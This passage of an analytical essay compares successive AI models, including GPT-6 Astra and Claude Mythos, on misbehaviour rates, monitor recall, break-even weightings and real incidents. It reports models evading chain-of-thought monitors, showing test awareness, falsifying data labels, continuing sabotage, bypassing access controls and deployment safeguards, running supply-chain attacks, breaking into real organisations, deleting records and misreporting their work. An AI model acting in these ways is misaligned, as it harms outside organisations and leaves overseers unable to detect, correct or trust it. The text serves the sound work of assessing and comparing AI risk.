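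Weights should also stay the same from one model to the next. The *Handbook* accepts fixed weights for following a trend, but recommends changing them when the aim is to set priorities. Suppose a company values a leak at $1,000 when it scores the older model and $10,000 when it scores the newer one. The scores are $32,000 and $73,000, so harm seems to have more than doubled. If the company uses $1,000 for both models, harm falls by 41%, and if it uses $10,000 for both, harm rises by 46%. If the company learns that leaks are worse than it thought, it should rescore the older model with the new value.

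If weights are fixed in advance, a new model may fail in a way nobody anticipated, and that failure would get no weight. The developer can publish the planned result first and then a revised one that includes the new class of failure, labelled as added afterwards. Fixing weights early also doesn't make them right, because a developer who already knows from internal tests that leaks are rising can commit to a low weight for them in advance. A range of weights agreed with customers or outside experts would be harder to manipulate.

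### Weights as values

One could reply that this treats weights as having a correct value, when they partly express what people care about. The *Handbook* describes weights as value judgments whatever method produces them. Foster and colleagues object that nobody can say whose values an index should use.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. Two customers may have the same values but stand to lose different amounts from a leak. Other disagreements, such as how much a company should care about strangers whose data its agent exposes, remain even when the facts are clear, so more testing will not resolve them.

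The verdict also depends on how an analyst asks experts about their values. In one method the *Handbook* describes, experts divide a fixed number of points among the measures. If they have 100 whole points and must give each class at least one, they can weight a leak at most 98 times as heavily as a false claim, so the newer model would win whatever they believed. Asking how many deletions they would accept to prevent one leak would allow a much wider range of answers.

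Reasonable disagreement also has limits. Hardly anyone thinks a false claim of success is worse than a leaked password, and if one model dominates another under that order, everyone who accepts the order should agree on which is better. Seth and McGillivray go further and exclude weights that count only one measure, because these defeat the purpose of having several. That is sensible for an index of human development, but less so for AI failures, where someone may reasonably want to cap the gravest harms rather than weigh them against lesser ones.

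Where people's values differ, a developer can publish the failure counts for each class and the break-even condition along with its own verdict. Customers can then apply their own weights without rerunning the tests.

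## GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra compared

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor. It may therefore fail less often, while its remaining failures may be harder to notice. OpenAI has published enough figures to test how robust the improvement is, and two outside groups have run their own tests.

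### The coding simulation

The largest comparison starts from 54,218 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI kept each conversation up to the last turn and had both models write a new final turn. Neither model could affect a real system. Another language model produced the tools' responses, and it could run code in a rebuilt copy of the workspace to work them out. A monitor then judged each model's *chain of thought*, its written reasoning, and gave the turn a category of misbehaviour and a severity level from 0 to 4.

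| Severity level | Sol | Astra | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 3 | 73 (0.135% of tasks) | 34 (0.063%) | −53% |
| 1 or 2 | about 10,550 (19.46%) | about 7,380 (13.62%) | −30% |

Both models got the same requests at the same points in the same conversations, so the results don't depend on which model people trust with harder work. The results are therefore better evidence about propensity than the SWE-chat figures, where each model had different tasks.

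The fall at level 3 is unlikely to be due to chance. If both models were equally prone to such behaviour, a split as lopsided as 73 to 34 would occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 comparisons. The size of the fall is less certain, with a 95% interval of about 30% to 69%.

Level 3 also covers some failures that are much more serious than others. In one of Astra's cases, a user wanted fake accounts added to a workspace used for testing, and Astra got around the access controls by writing the accounts directly into the database. In another, a safeguard allowed only code from the main branch to go live, and Astra rewrote the deployment script so that it could try to release unreviewed code. The second could do much more damage than the first. The average level 3 failure could therefore have become worse even though the number of level 3 failures has halved.

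OpenAI checked the simulation by showing Sol pairs of real and simulated versions and asking which was real. Sol picked Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean Sol couldn't tell them apart, so the simulation is fairly realistic. But OpenAI considers the results more informative about risk inside the company than outside it, because customers use the model differently.

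### Does Astra dominate Sol?

Astra passes the dominance test at every threshold that can be checked with these figures. It has no more flags than Sol at level 4, fewer at level 3 or above, and fewer at level 1 or above (13.7% of tasks against 19.6%). The test can't be run at level 2 or above because OpenAI reports levels 1 and 2 together. Astra might fail there if most of Sol's flags in that combined group are level 1 and most of Astra's are level 2.

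This gap probably doesn't matter much. In the most extreme case, all of Sol's minor flags would be level 1 and all of Astra's would be level 2. Even then, Astra would score better unless a level 2 flag counted at least 1.43 times as much as a level 1 flag. With a more realistic split, the ratio would have to be much higher.

Flags for deception, concealed uncertainty, sending data out and *reward hacking* (gaming the measure of success) were less common for Astra than for Sol, but flags for searching for credentials were more common. Astra therefore doesn't dominate Sol if each kind of failure counts separately. Searching for credentials is less serious than leaking them, the class C failure in the invented example, but it can be a step towards a leak. In one of Astra's level 3 cases, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret token from a running service's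 settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service.

### Break-even points

OpenAI doesn't calculate how much would have to change for its verdict to reverse, but the break-even points follow from its counts by simple division:

| What changes between Sol and Astra | Level 3 | Levels 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor's recall for Astra as a share of its recall for Sol | 47% | 70% |
| Amount of comparable work | 2.15 times | 1.43 times |
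| Average damage per failure | 2.15 times | 1.43 times |

If the monitor's recall for Astra was below about 47% of its recall for Sol, the actual rate of level 3 behaviour did not fall. Total level 3 failures will also rise if people give Astra more than 2.15 times as much comparable work as they gave Sol.

These changes can also happen together. Suppose recall for Astra is 80% of recall for Sol, people give Astra one and a half times as much work, and its average level 3 failure does 25% more damage. Each change alone is well short of its break-even point, but together they would make Astra's total harm from level 3 failures about 9% higher than Sol's.

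The comparison could also reverse at level 4, where neither model had any failures. By the rule of three, finding none in 54,218 tasks is compatible with a true rate of about three per 54,218. If Astra's rate were that high and Sol's were zero, Astra's three level 4 failures would cancel out its 39 fewer level 3 flags at a weight of 13 level 3 flags per failure, and any higher weight would favor Sol. Counting Astra's roughly 3,170 fewer minor flags at a hundredth of a level 3 flag each raises that break-even weight to about 24.

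That is a worst case, since Sol's rate could equally be higher. But many people would consider a failure that is part of a broader misaligned plan more than 24 times as bad as a level 3 failure. For them, the simulation is too small to establish that Astra is the safer model.

### What a monitor can see

The recall threshold matters because the monitor relied on the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less. In separate tests, OpenAI had another model answer questions about what Sol or Astra had done and compared its answers with known results:

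| What the monitor sees | Monitorability of Astra compared with Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is long |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

OpenAI attributes most of the fall to shorter chains of thought, some almost empty, that leave out the evidence a monitor needs. The higher score for actions is partly good news, because Astra's final answers are sometimes more open about what influenced them. But in one test, both models concealed the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better only because it hid them less skilfully.

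These scores cannot be used in the recall correction, because they combine the share of real cases the monitor catches with the share of innocent ones it leaves alone, and because they come from different tasks. Still, they make some falls in recall more plausible than others. Extracting a token or rewriting a deployment script leaves traces in the log of actions, and OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor can recognise many highly destructive actions without seeing the model's reasoning. It therefore seems unlikely that recall for level 3 behaviour fell by more than half. An exaggerated claim of success is much harder to tell from an honest mistake. OpenAI usually grades such claims as low severity, and at levels 1 and 2 a 30% fall in recall would cancel the whole improvement.

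Monitoring could also fail because a model tries to evade it. When OpenAI instructed the models to evade monitoring, Astra succeeded more often than Sol. Unlike Sol, Astra also sometimes tried to evade monitoring merely because it knew about the monitor. A specially designed monitor that could see everything still caught nearly all the sabotage in OpenAI's tests.

Astra's users may still have better protection than Sol's did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a system of classifiers that checks Astra's reasoning and actions during real use and automatically stops activity that looks unauthorised. If the system works well, it lowers expected harm even though Astra's failures are harder to notice.

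### Awareness of being tested

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. Astra's reasoning showed this suspicion in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol.

Astra's explicit mentions of being tested can't explain much of the improvement. Even if Astra behaved perfectly whenever it mentioned a test, and would have misbehaved in those tasks as often as in the rest had it not been aware of the test, it would have had about 38 level 3 flags without that awareness instead of 34, still far below Sol's 73.

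Unspoken awareness is harder to rule out, because Astra has much more control than Sol over what it writes in its chain of thought. When OpenAI told the models to follow rules about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 60.9% of chains of thought of roughly 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) and Sol in 16.1%. But to explain the whole difference, unspoken awareness would have had to prevent 39 level 3 failures, more than half of those Astra would have committed without it.

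### Workplace tests

OpenAI also tested the models in realistic office software, including e-mail, web browsers and sales tools. Ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions made mistakes likely, though every task had a safe solution. By default, users' agents receive a confirmation policy that sets out when they must ask before acting, so OpenAI ran the tests with and without it. These are the shares of tests with a misaligned outcome:

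| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, default policy | Astra, default policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data sent out | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
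| Service disruption | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Circumvented restriction | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Astra does at least as well as Sol in every row, with or without the policy, so no weighting of the outcomes can rank Sol higher. Astra had 82% fewer misaligned outcomes than Sol without the policy, the condition that shows propensity more directly, and just over 60% fewer with it. The difference is smaller with the policy because the policy prevents many of Sol's failures and few of Astra's.

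The failures that are probably hardest to undo also fell by less than the total. With the default policy, Astra made 42% fewer unauthorised transactions than Sol and sent data out 49% less often, but it sent 83% fewer unauthorised messages. A company mainly worried about data leaks can therefore expect about half as many from Astra in such situations, not a third as many.

The models differed more on tests of whether they respect barriers. In one test, after a second model blocked an action as unsafe, Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In another, the models met warnings such as an "access denied" message, and Sol looked for a way past them in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI wrote both tests after Astra's training, so Astra can't have learned their particular tasks.

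A third test used the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models break into an assigned target. OpenAI added an easier target, which the models were not supposed to attack, to the surrounding test equipment. Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that the test covers only two planted services in unusually difficult challenges. Since level 3 flags in ordinary coding fell only by about half, most customers will probably see a smaller improvement than Astra's zeros suggest.

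### Apollo's tests

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had access to a nearly final version of Astra for three days. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the prompt included an explanation of how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs.

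The gap between 0.17% and 36% is far too large to be chance, even with only 100 runs for Sol. But in its remaining failures, Astra sometimes repeated a false claim or withheld a correction when researchers asked follow-up questions. A person who relied on asking the model would have missed some of the false labels.

Apollo concludes that the low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence about whether Astra is aligned, because the model often showed awareness of being tested and Apollo had little time for testing. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra showed this awareness in 50.6% of samples. At the next setting down, it did so in 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Transformer, a publication about AI, also notes OpenAI's admission that it would probably fail to catch Astra if the model deliberately underperformed in tests.

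### Supply-chain attacks

Astra did worse than Sol in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) describes how models behaved when given difficult cybersecurity challenges. A *supply-chain attack* plants malicious code in software that other people's systems rely on. The tested models seemed to have internet access, but everything they could reach was simulated by language models. AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks.

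Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. This sustained deception looks closer to OpenAI's level 4 than to most of the level 3 cases in the coding simulation.

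OpenAI's system card also reports AISI's testing of Astra, but gives the rate as 12% (60 of 499 samples) rather than 29.2%. The two figures must cover different runs or count different things. The 29.2% is the one to compare with Sol, because AISI published it alongside Sol's 6.3%, though even 12% would be nearly twice Sol's rate. The 12% is the one to use for judging the effect of clearer instructions. When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was out of bounds, the number of samples with such behaviour fell to 2 of 500, so a customer could prevent most of these attacks with a clearer prompt.

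Some of the increase may be because Astra is better at finishing attacks, rather than more inclined to start them. But AISI also found more unsanctioned attack activity of various kinds from Astra than from Sol, which suggests that greater skill doesn't explain the whole increase.

Astra often asked for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval even after recognising that the reply was probably automated. A real person could have refused, so Astra's attacks may be easier to stop in practice than its 29.2% suggests. A company that runs agents overnight with nobody watching would lose that advantage.

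Awareness of the simulation could have raised Astra's rate in this test, though it might have lowered the rate elsewhere. Astra often considered that its environment might be fake, and perhaps it attacked only because it believed nobody would be hurt. That possibility offers limited reassurance, because models from other developers have mistaken real systems for simulated ones and then acted outside their instructions.

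AISI's result can outweigh the coding simulation's even if tasks like AISI's are rare. Astra had about 0.07 fewer level 3 flags than Sol per 100 tasks in the coding simulation, but completed about 23 more attacks per 100 runs in AISI's tests. If one attack counts as much as ten level 3 flags, Astra does more harm overall than Sol once about one task in 3,200 resembles AISI's scenario. If safeguards stopped 99% of the attacks, the threshold would be about one task in 32. Few customers give a model hacking challenges that often, so for most of them, whether Astra is an improvement depends mainly on whether OpenAI's safeguards work.

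### Greater capability and real incidents

Astra's hacking skill also increases the potential severity of its failures. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted route to a break-in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra took control of its target in every run it completed, while Sol always failed. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error made the attack easier.

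Astra's greater skill makes little difference to many coding failures, such as giving a helper program too many permissions, but it matters more when a model tries to break into a system. If Sol tries ten times and always fails, and Astra tries once and succeeds, the propensity to attempt break-ins has fallen by 90%, but only Astra has done any harm.

Sol was involved in a serious real-world incident. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, disclosed that AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that OpenAI had reduced the cyber safeguards on Sol and an unreleased model for this testing. OpenAI maintains that Astra was not involved and that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the attack.

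The incident is evidence that Sol's failures can cause serious harm in practice, but it is weak evidence that Astra is better. OpenAI tightened its controls afterwards, so Astra's later record reflects those controls as well as the model. The incident arose in an evaluation, while the coding simulation covers only ordinary coding work, so an estimate of Sol's total harm based on that simulation would have missed its most serious known failure.

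A rate per task also describes such an incident poorly. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Counting this as 700 failures would ignore that the agents were cooperating, while counting it as one would hide how many took part. A simulation that samples one turn from one agent can't show how readily agents get each other to join. OpenAI tested for this separately with a simulated message board that encouraged improper behaviour. Sol followed the board's instructions in 52% of samples and Astra in none.

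AISI had a smaller incident of its own the same month, when it gave agents live internet access. Sol took two unsanctioned actions, both in one of its 35 runs. OpenAI notes that nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could use the internet. One run in 35 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 15%, so the result can't confirm the 6.3% rate from AISI's simulation. It does show that such behaviour also occurs outside simulations.

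### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

The improvement from Sol to Astra did not continue smoothly. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision probably reduced expected harm, but a chart of released models would now leave out a step backwards. An assessment of whether OpenAI's training methods are improving should include the models it decided not to release.

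OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra. Its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests. But GPT-6.2 Astra is more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and it shows more awareness of being tested. In some tests it is also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought.

This combination makes the similar scores less reassuring. If the number of flags stays level while recall falls by a fifth, real failures rise by a quarter. People may also use the new model more because it is cheaper. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. If the lower price also doubled the amount of work people gave it, total failures would be about two and a half times as high.

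## Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview and their successors

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the successor to Claude Opus 4.6, to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. The company called it the best-aligned model it had released and also rated its alignment risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Both claims can be true, but only if the model's greater capacity for harm outweighs its lower tendency to misbehave, and Anthropic published no calculation showing that it does.

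### Why a better-behaved model can be riskier

The argument in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview can be set out like this:

1. In comparable situations, Mythos Preview misbehaves less often than earlier models.
2. When it does misbehave, it can do more damage, especially because it is much better at hacking.
3. It often solves problems in ways an ordinary user wouldn't expect, so casual supervision catches less.
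4. Because it is so capable, people give it more autonomy and wider access, and watch it less closely.
5. Therefore its overall risk can be higher than that of its predecessors.

Anthropic compares the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in more danger by leading them up harder climbs.

The conclusion follows because it says only that the risk *can* be higher. Whether it *is* higher depends on how much each factor changed.

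There is good evidence for the second premise. In one test, models had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 managed this twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded in 70.8% of 250 trials, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a later model. The two figures come from different set-ups, and the trials left out some of the browser's usual defences, but these factors don't easily explain a gap of at least seventyfold.

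Anthropic's internal use of early versions of Mythos Preview provided evidence for the fourth premise. Staff used these versions widely, and Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, and it stopped all users' similar jobs despite warnings to be careful. In another, it posted internal technical material on a public website. The jobs can be rerun with more time and computing, but nobody can be sure of removing every copy of material that has been public. Anthropic says that even these early versions were less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6, and it attributes the increase in incidents mainly to wider use.

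The higher rating also partly reflects doubt about the evidence. Anthropic has only "moderate confidence" that Mythos Preview would not attempt the harmful actions the company considered, and less confidence than it had for earlier models. One reason is that the model is somewhat better at acting covertly, so its clean test results are less reassuring. A model's risk rating can therefore rise even if no one has seen it behave worse.

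### How the risk report reaches its verdict

Since harm requires both an attempt and a success, Anthropic judges the two separately in its risk report for Mythos Preview. It assesses alignment to judge whether the model would attempt something harmful, and monitoring and security to judge whether the attempt would succeed. It applies both assessments to six routes to harm inside the company:

- doing safety research badly on purpose, a little at a time
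- sabotaging a few important safety experiments
- planting weaknesses in code for later models to exploit
- corrupting later models' training data
- copying a model's weights (its learned parameters) to an outside server and running it there
- running an unmonitored copy of a model on Anthropic's own computers

For each route, the report lists reasons for thinking the risk is small and grades how strongly each one supports that conclusion, but it doesn't multiply any numbers. Of the 21 reasons in its summary table, 11 are graded "moderate" and 10 "weak".

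This avoids the error of multiplying average rates as if they were independent. If a model attempts something harmful in 1 of every 1,000 opportunities and monitoring misses 1 attempt in 100, the product is one success per 100,000 opportunities. But if the model acts only where monitoring can't detect it, the real success rate is close to 1 in 1,000. The two assessments are linked in this way because a model that hides its intentions well is harder both to test and to monitor.

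Nobody outside Anthropic can check how 11 moderate reasons and 10 weak ones add up to a risk of "very low", because the company states no rule for combining them. A reader who thinks one of the moderate reasons should be rated weak can't tell whether the verdict would change. "Higher than for previous models" could mean a 5% rise or a fivefold one. Anthropic could have given a range, or at least said roughly how many times higher it thought the risk was, without false precision.

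The report is more useful on how detectability and reversibility interact. Anthropic argues that for some routes to harm, catching even a small share of attempts would be enough, because staff would then search for the rest and undo most of the damage. Suppose a route takes 50 actions and the monitor has an independent 10% chance of catching each one. The chance that it misses all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If one irreversible action is enough, the same monitor fails 90% of the time. This is why the report places little weight on monitoring as a protection against the launch of an unmonitored copy of the model, where a single success could have serious consequences.

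Anthropic also tested its alignment audits by planting misbehaviour in models and checking whether the auditors found it. The auditors succeeded in three earlier exercises but failed in the latest, where the model put bugs into code only after several sessions with the same memory file. Anthropic's monitoring did catch this model. The "moderate" grades for lack of propensity are based partly on these audits, which can miss narrow misbehaviour.

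### The tenfold break-even

The clearest published fall in misbehaviour is in a test of destructive actions. The model takes over a half-finished task that is hard to complete without side effects, and it works under time pressure with no one to ask for guidance. Another model simulates the tools. A failure is *destructive* if the model disrupts other users or services, and *ineffective* if it gives up without looking properly for a safe solution.

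According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview failed destructively in 0.3% of cases and ineffectively in another 0.5%. The system card shows the older models' results in a chart, which *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the card, reads as follows:

| Model | All failures | Growth in harm per failure × exposure that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 25.0% | |
| Opus 4.6 | 8.2% | 3 times |
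| Mythos Preview | 0.8% | 10 times |

On these figures, Mythos Preview would do more harm than Opus 4.6 only if harm per failure multiplied by exposure grew more than about tenfold. This could happen if people gave the model three times as much comparable work and each failure did three and a half times as much damage.

But the 0.8% includes ineffective failures, which usually do little harm. The break-even for destructive actions alone depends on what share of Opus 4.6's 8.2% was destructive. It would be about 27 times if all of those failures were destructive, and about 3.4 times if only one in eight was.

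A more realistic test gives a much lower break-even point. Anthropic took real coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and cut each one off just before that action. Both models then chose what to do next. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18% to 25% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 40% to 48%. The rate roughly halved, so roughly twofold growth would cancel the gain. Anthropic cautions that the size of the difference depends heavily on which model produced the sessions. The rates are far higher than in ordinary use because the test included only sessions in which a model had originally acted destructively.

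Both tests give little evidence about the six routes in the risk report, because they measure reckless actions such as deleting files to finish a task faster, whereas corrupting a later model's training data would take planning and concealment. Anthropic also built both tests around a problem it had already noticed in early versions, and it adjusted the model's training with that problem in mind. Mythos Preview may therefore have improved more on reckless actions than on misbehaviour nobody was looking for. The incidents also happened in long sessions on networked computers, conditions that Anthropic's automated audits don't reproduce well.

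A test closer to those routes had the opposite result. An outside group gave models a record of AI research in which an agent had already begun to undermine the work, and let them continue. An early version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. The early version's sabotage was also harder to detect. When the models continued the sabotage, the early version's output misrepresented its reasoning 65% of the time, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. Multiplying these rates gives covert sabotage in about 8% of the early version's runs and 0.15% of Opus 4.6's, roughly a fiftyfold difference.

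Anthropic notes that a model would rarely encounter such a record unless a model had already started the sabotage, and Mythos Preview never started any in the group's tests. The result is therefore only weak evidence that research at Anthropic is in danger. But if each kind of failure counts separately, Mythos Preview can't dominate Opus 4.6, because it did not improve on this kind. That also means there is no improvement here for wider use to offset.

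Tenfold growth is more plausible for some failures than for others. The Firefox results suggest that harm per attempt could have risen far more than tenfold for misbehaviour that involves breaking into systems. Harm from deleted files probably hasn't grown that much, because hacking skill doesn't make deleting a file more damaging. A single break-even for the whole model therefore hides the cases where the gain is most likely to disappear.

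### Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5

Anthropic has rated alignment risk again for later models. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is available to the public, while Mythos 5 is available only to vetted partners.

| Model | Behaviour in alignment tests | Alignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Better than all earlier Claude models | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
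| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Better than Opus 4.7, similar to Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (June 2026) | Similar to Opus 4.8, slightly worse than Mythos Preview | Low |

The ratings don't all cover the same models. In April, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview's actions, and in May it rated the risk from misaligned actions by "our models", which still included Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 behaves about as well as Mythos Preview and is less capable, so its own risk may well be lower, but a single rating for all the models can't show this.

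It is also unclear how far "low" is from "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 says in its summary that risk "remains" low, which suggests no change, but Axios has reported that the company raised its estimate. A rise would make sense because Mythos 5 is more capable than Mythos Preview and behaves slightly worse, and because releasing Fable 5 to the public opened new routes to harm.

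The misbehaviour rates published with these models are mostly upper limits. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 tried to get round a restriction on its network access in under 0.01% of monitored completions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* also gives a rate of under 0.01% for Mythos Preview getting round restrictions. Because both figures are upper limits, they can't show whether the rate rose or fell. Anthropic judges that Opus 4.8 evades network restrictions about as often as Mythos Preview does, and evades other restrictions less often.

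Such rates also look very small because they are measured per completion. A completion is one response from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds in a session. If a session contains 200 completions and each has an independent 0.01% chance of an evasion, about 2% of sessions will contain at least one.

Opus 4.8 improved on some kinds of failure and got worse on others. It gave dishonest reports of its own coding work about a fifth as often as Mythos Preview, a failure much like class A in the invented example. But it was easier to hijack than Opus 4.7. When Anthropic hid hostile instructions in what the model saw on a computer screen, single attacks succeeded 7.1% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.5% against Opus 4.7, both with reasoning switched on. With safeguards, the rates were still 5.1% and 0.6%, although Anthropic's summary says that its safeguards close such gaps in practice.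 A customer whose agent reads untrusted websites or e-mail might reasonably have kept Opus 4.7, regardless of the alignment ratings.

### Break-ins at real organisations

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. It later found a fourth, from January. In all four, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The models were also running without their usual cyber safeguards.

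Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into third-party accounts but stopped when it realised they were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task.

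Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet was simulated. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had shown two forms of misalignment: they read the evidence in ways that let them carry on (*biased reasoning*), and they pursued the task even when this could do harm (*recklessness*). Anthropic had changed its view of the models' propensities, though the damage was the same under both descriptions.

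Anthropic now calls the incidents serious and more severe than the misbehaviour described in its earlier system cards, but points out that each model worked alone, stuck to the exercise it had been given and didn't try to hide what it had done. These points are reassuring about what the models might do next, but they don't reduce the harm to the company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted.

Anthropic's colour-coded assessment of the three incidents it has studied in depth has the same emphasis. It rates three aspects of each model's conduct from green to red. Mythos 5 gets two reds and an orange, while Opus 4.7 gets a green and two yellows, even though it took users' data and deleted records. Ranking these incidents by how worrying the models' reasoning was would therefore give a different order from ranking them by losses.

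Anthropic tested whether its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have caught the three incidents. They caught two but missed Mythos 5's, which Anthropic considers the most serious, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. A count of incidents based on these monitors would therefore have left out the most serious one. Newer monitors that can block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably.

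The incidents also show how much a failure rate depends on its denominator. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents involving six runs, a rate of 0.004%. But when Anthropic recreated Mythos 5's situation in a simulation, the model took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time. The first rate is low mostly because models were rarely in that situation.

Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions about 30% of the time. This is a large improvement, but giving the models about 2.7 times as many opportunities to act harmfully would cancel it, as would about 2.7 times as much damage per harmful action. The newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what they would do in a real one.

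None of this directly contradicts the ratings of "very low" and "low", which concern actions that could contribute to a much larger catastrophe later. An attack on one company may not do that. But Anthropic admits that it found no sign of misalignment this severe in testing before release, so the evidence behind the ratings was weaker than it had seemed. METR, the research organisation that examined the Hugging Face attack, has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently.

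### Deployment choices or worse models?

One objection is that the models haven't become worse. Anthropic chose to give Mythos Preview harder tasks, wider access and less supervision, and the break-ins began because someone made a mistake in setting up a test. Anthropic attributes the added risk from Mythos Preview to its capabilities and new uses, not to any decline in alignment. On this view, rising risk is a reason to change how companies use the models, but it isn't evidence that the models themselves are worse.

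The objection is largely right for Mythos Preview. A customer who gave it the same work and permissions as Opus 4.6 would probably see less harm from reckless actions, unless the average failure had become two to ten times as damaging.

The objection is weaker for Mythos 5, which behaved slightly worse than Mythos Preview in Anthropic's alignment tests. The simulated replication is stronger evidence because it put different models in the same situation, so deployment choices can't explain the rates of 80% and 30%. In the real incidents, too, one model stopped when it realised its targets were real, although it usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from earlier points.

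Deployment also depends on the model. People give a capable agent more freedom because it usually does well, and developers can predict that they will. An estimate of expected harm would therefore be too low if it assumed that customers would supervise Mythos Preview as closely as they supervised Opus 4.6.

Anthropic urged organisations using Mythos Preview to keep it away from settings where reckless actions could do damage that is hard to reverse. Customers who follow this sensible advice can get most of the benefit of the lower failure rate. But the advice protects only people who have a say in how the model is used, and the owners of the 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's package had no say.
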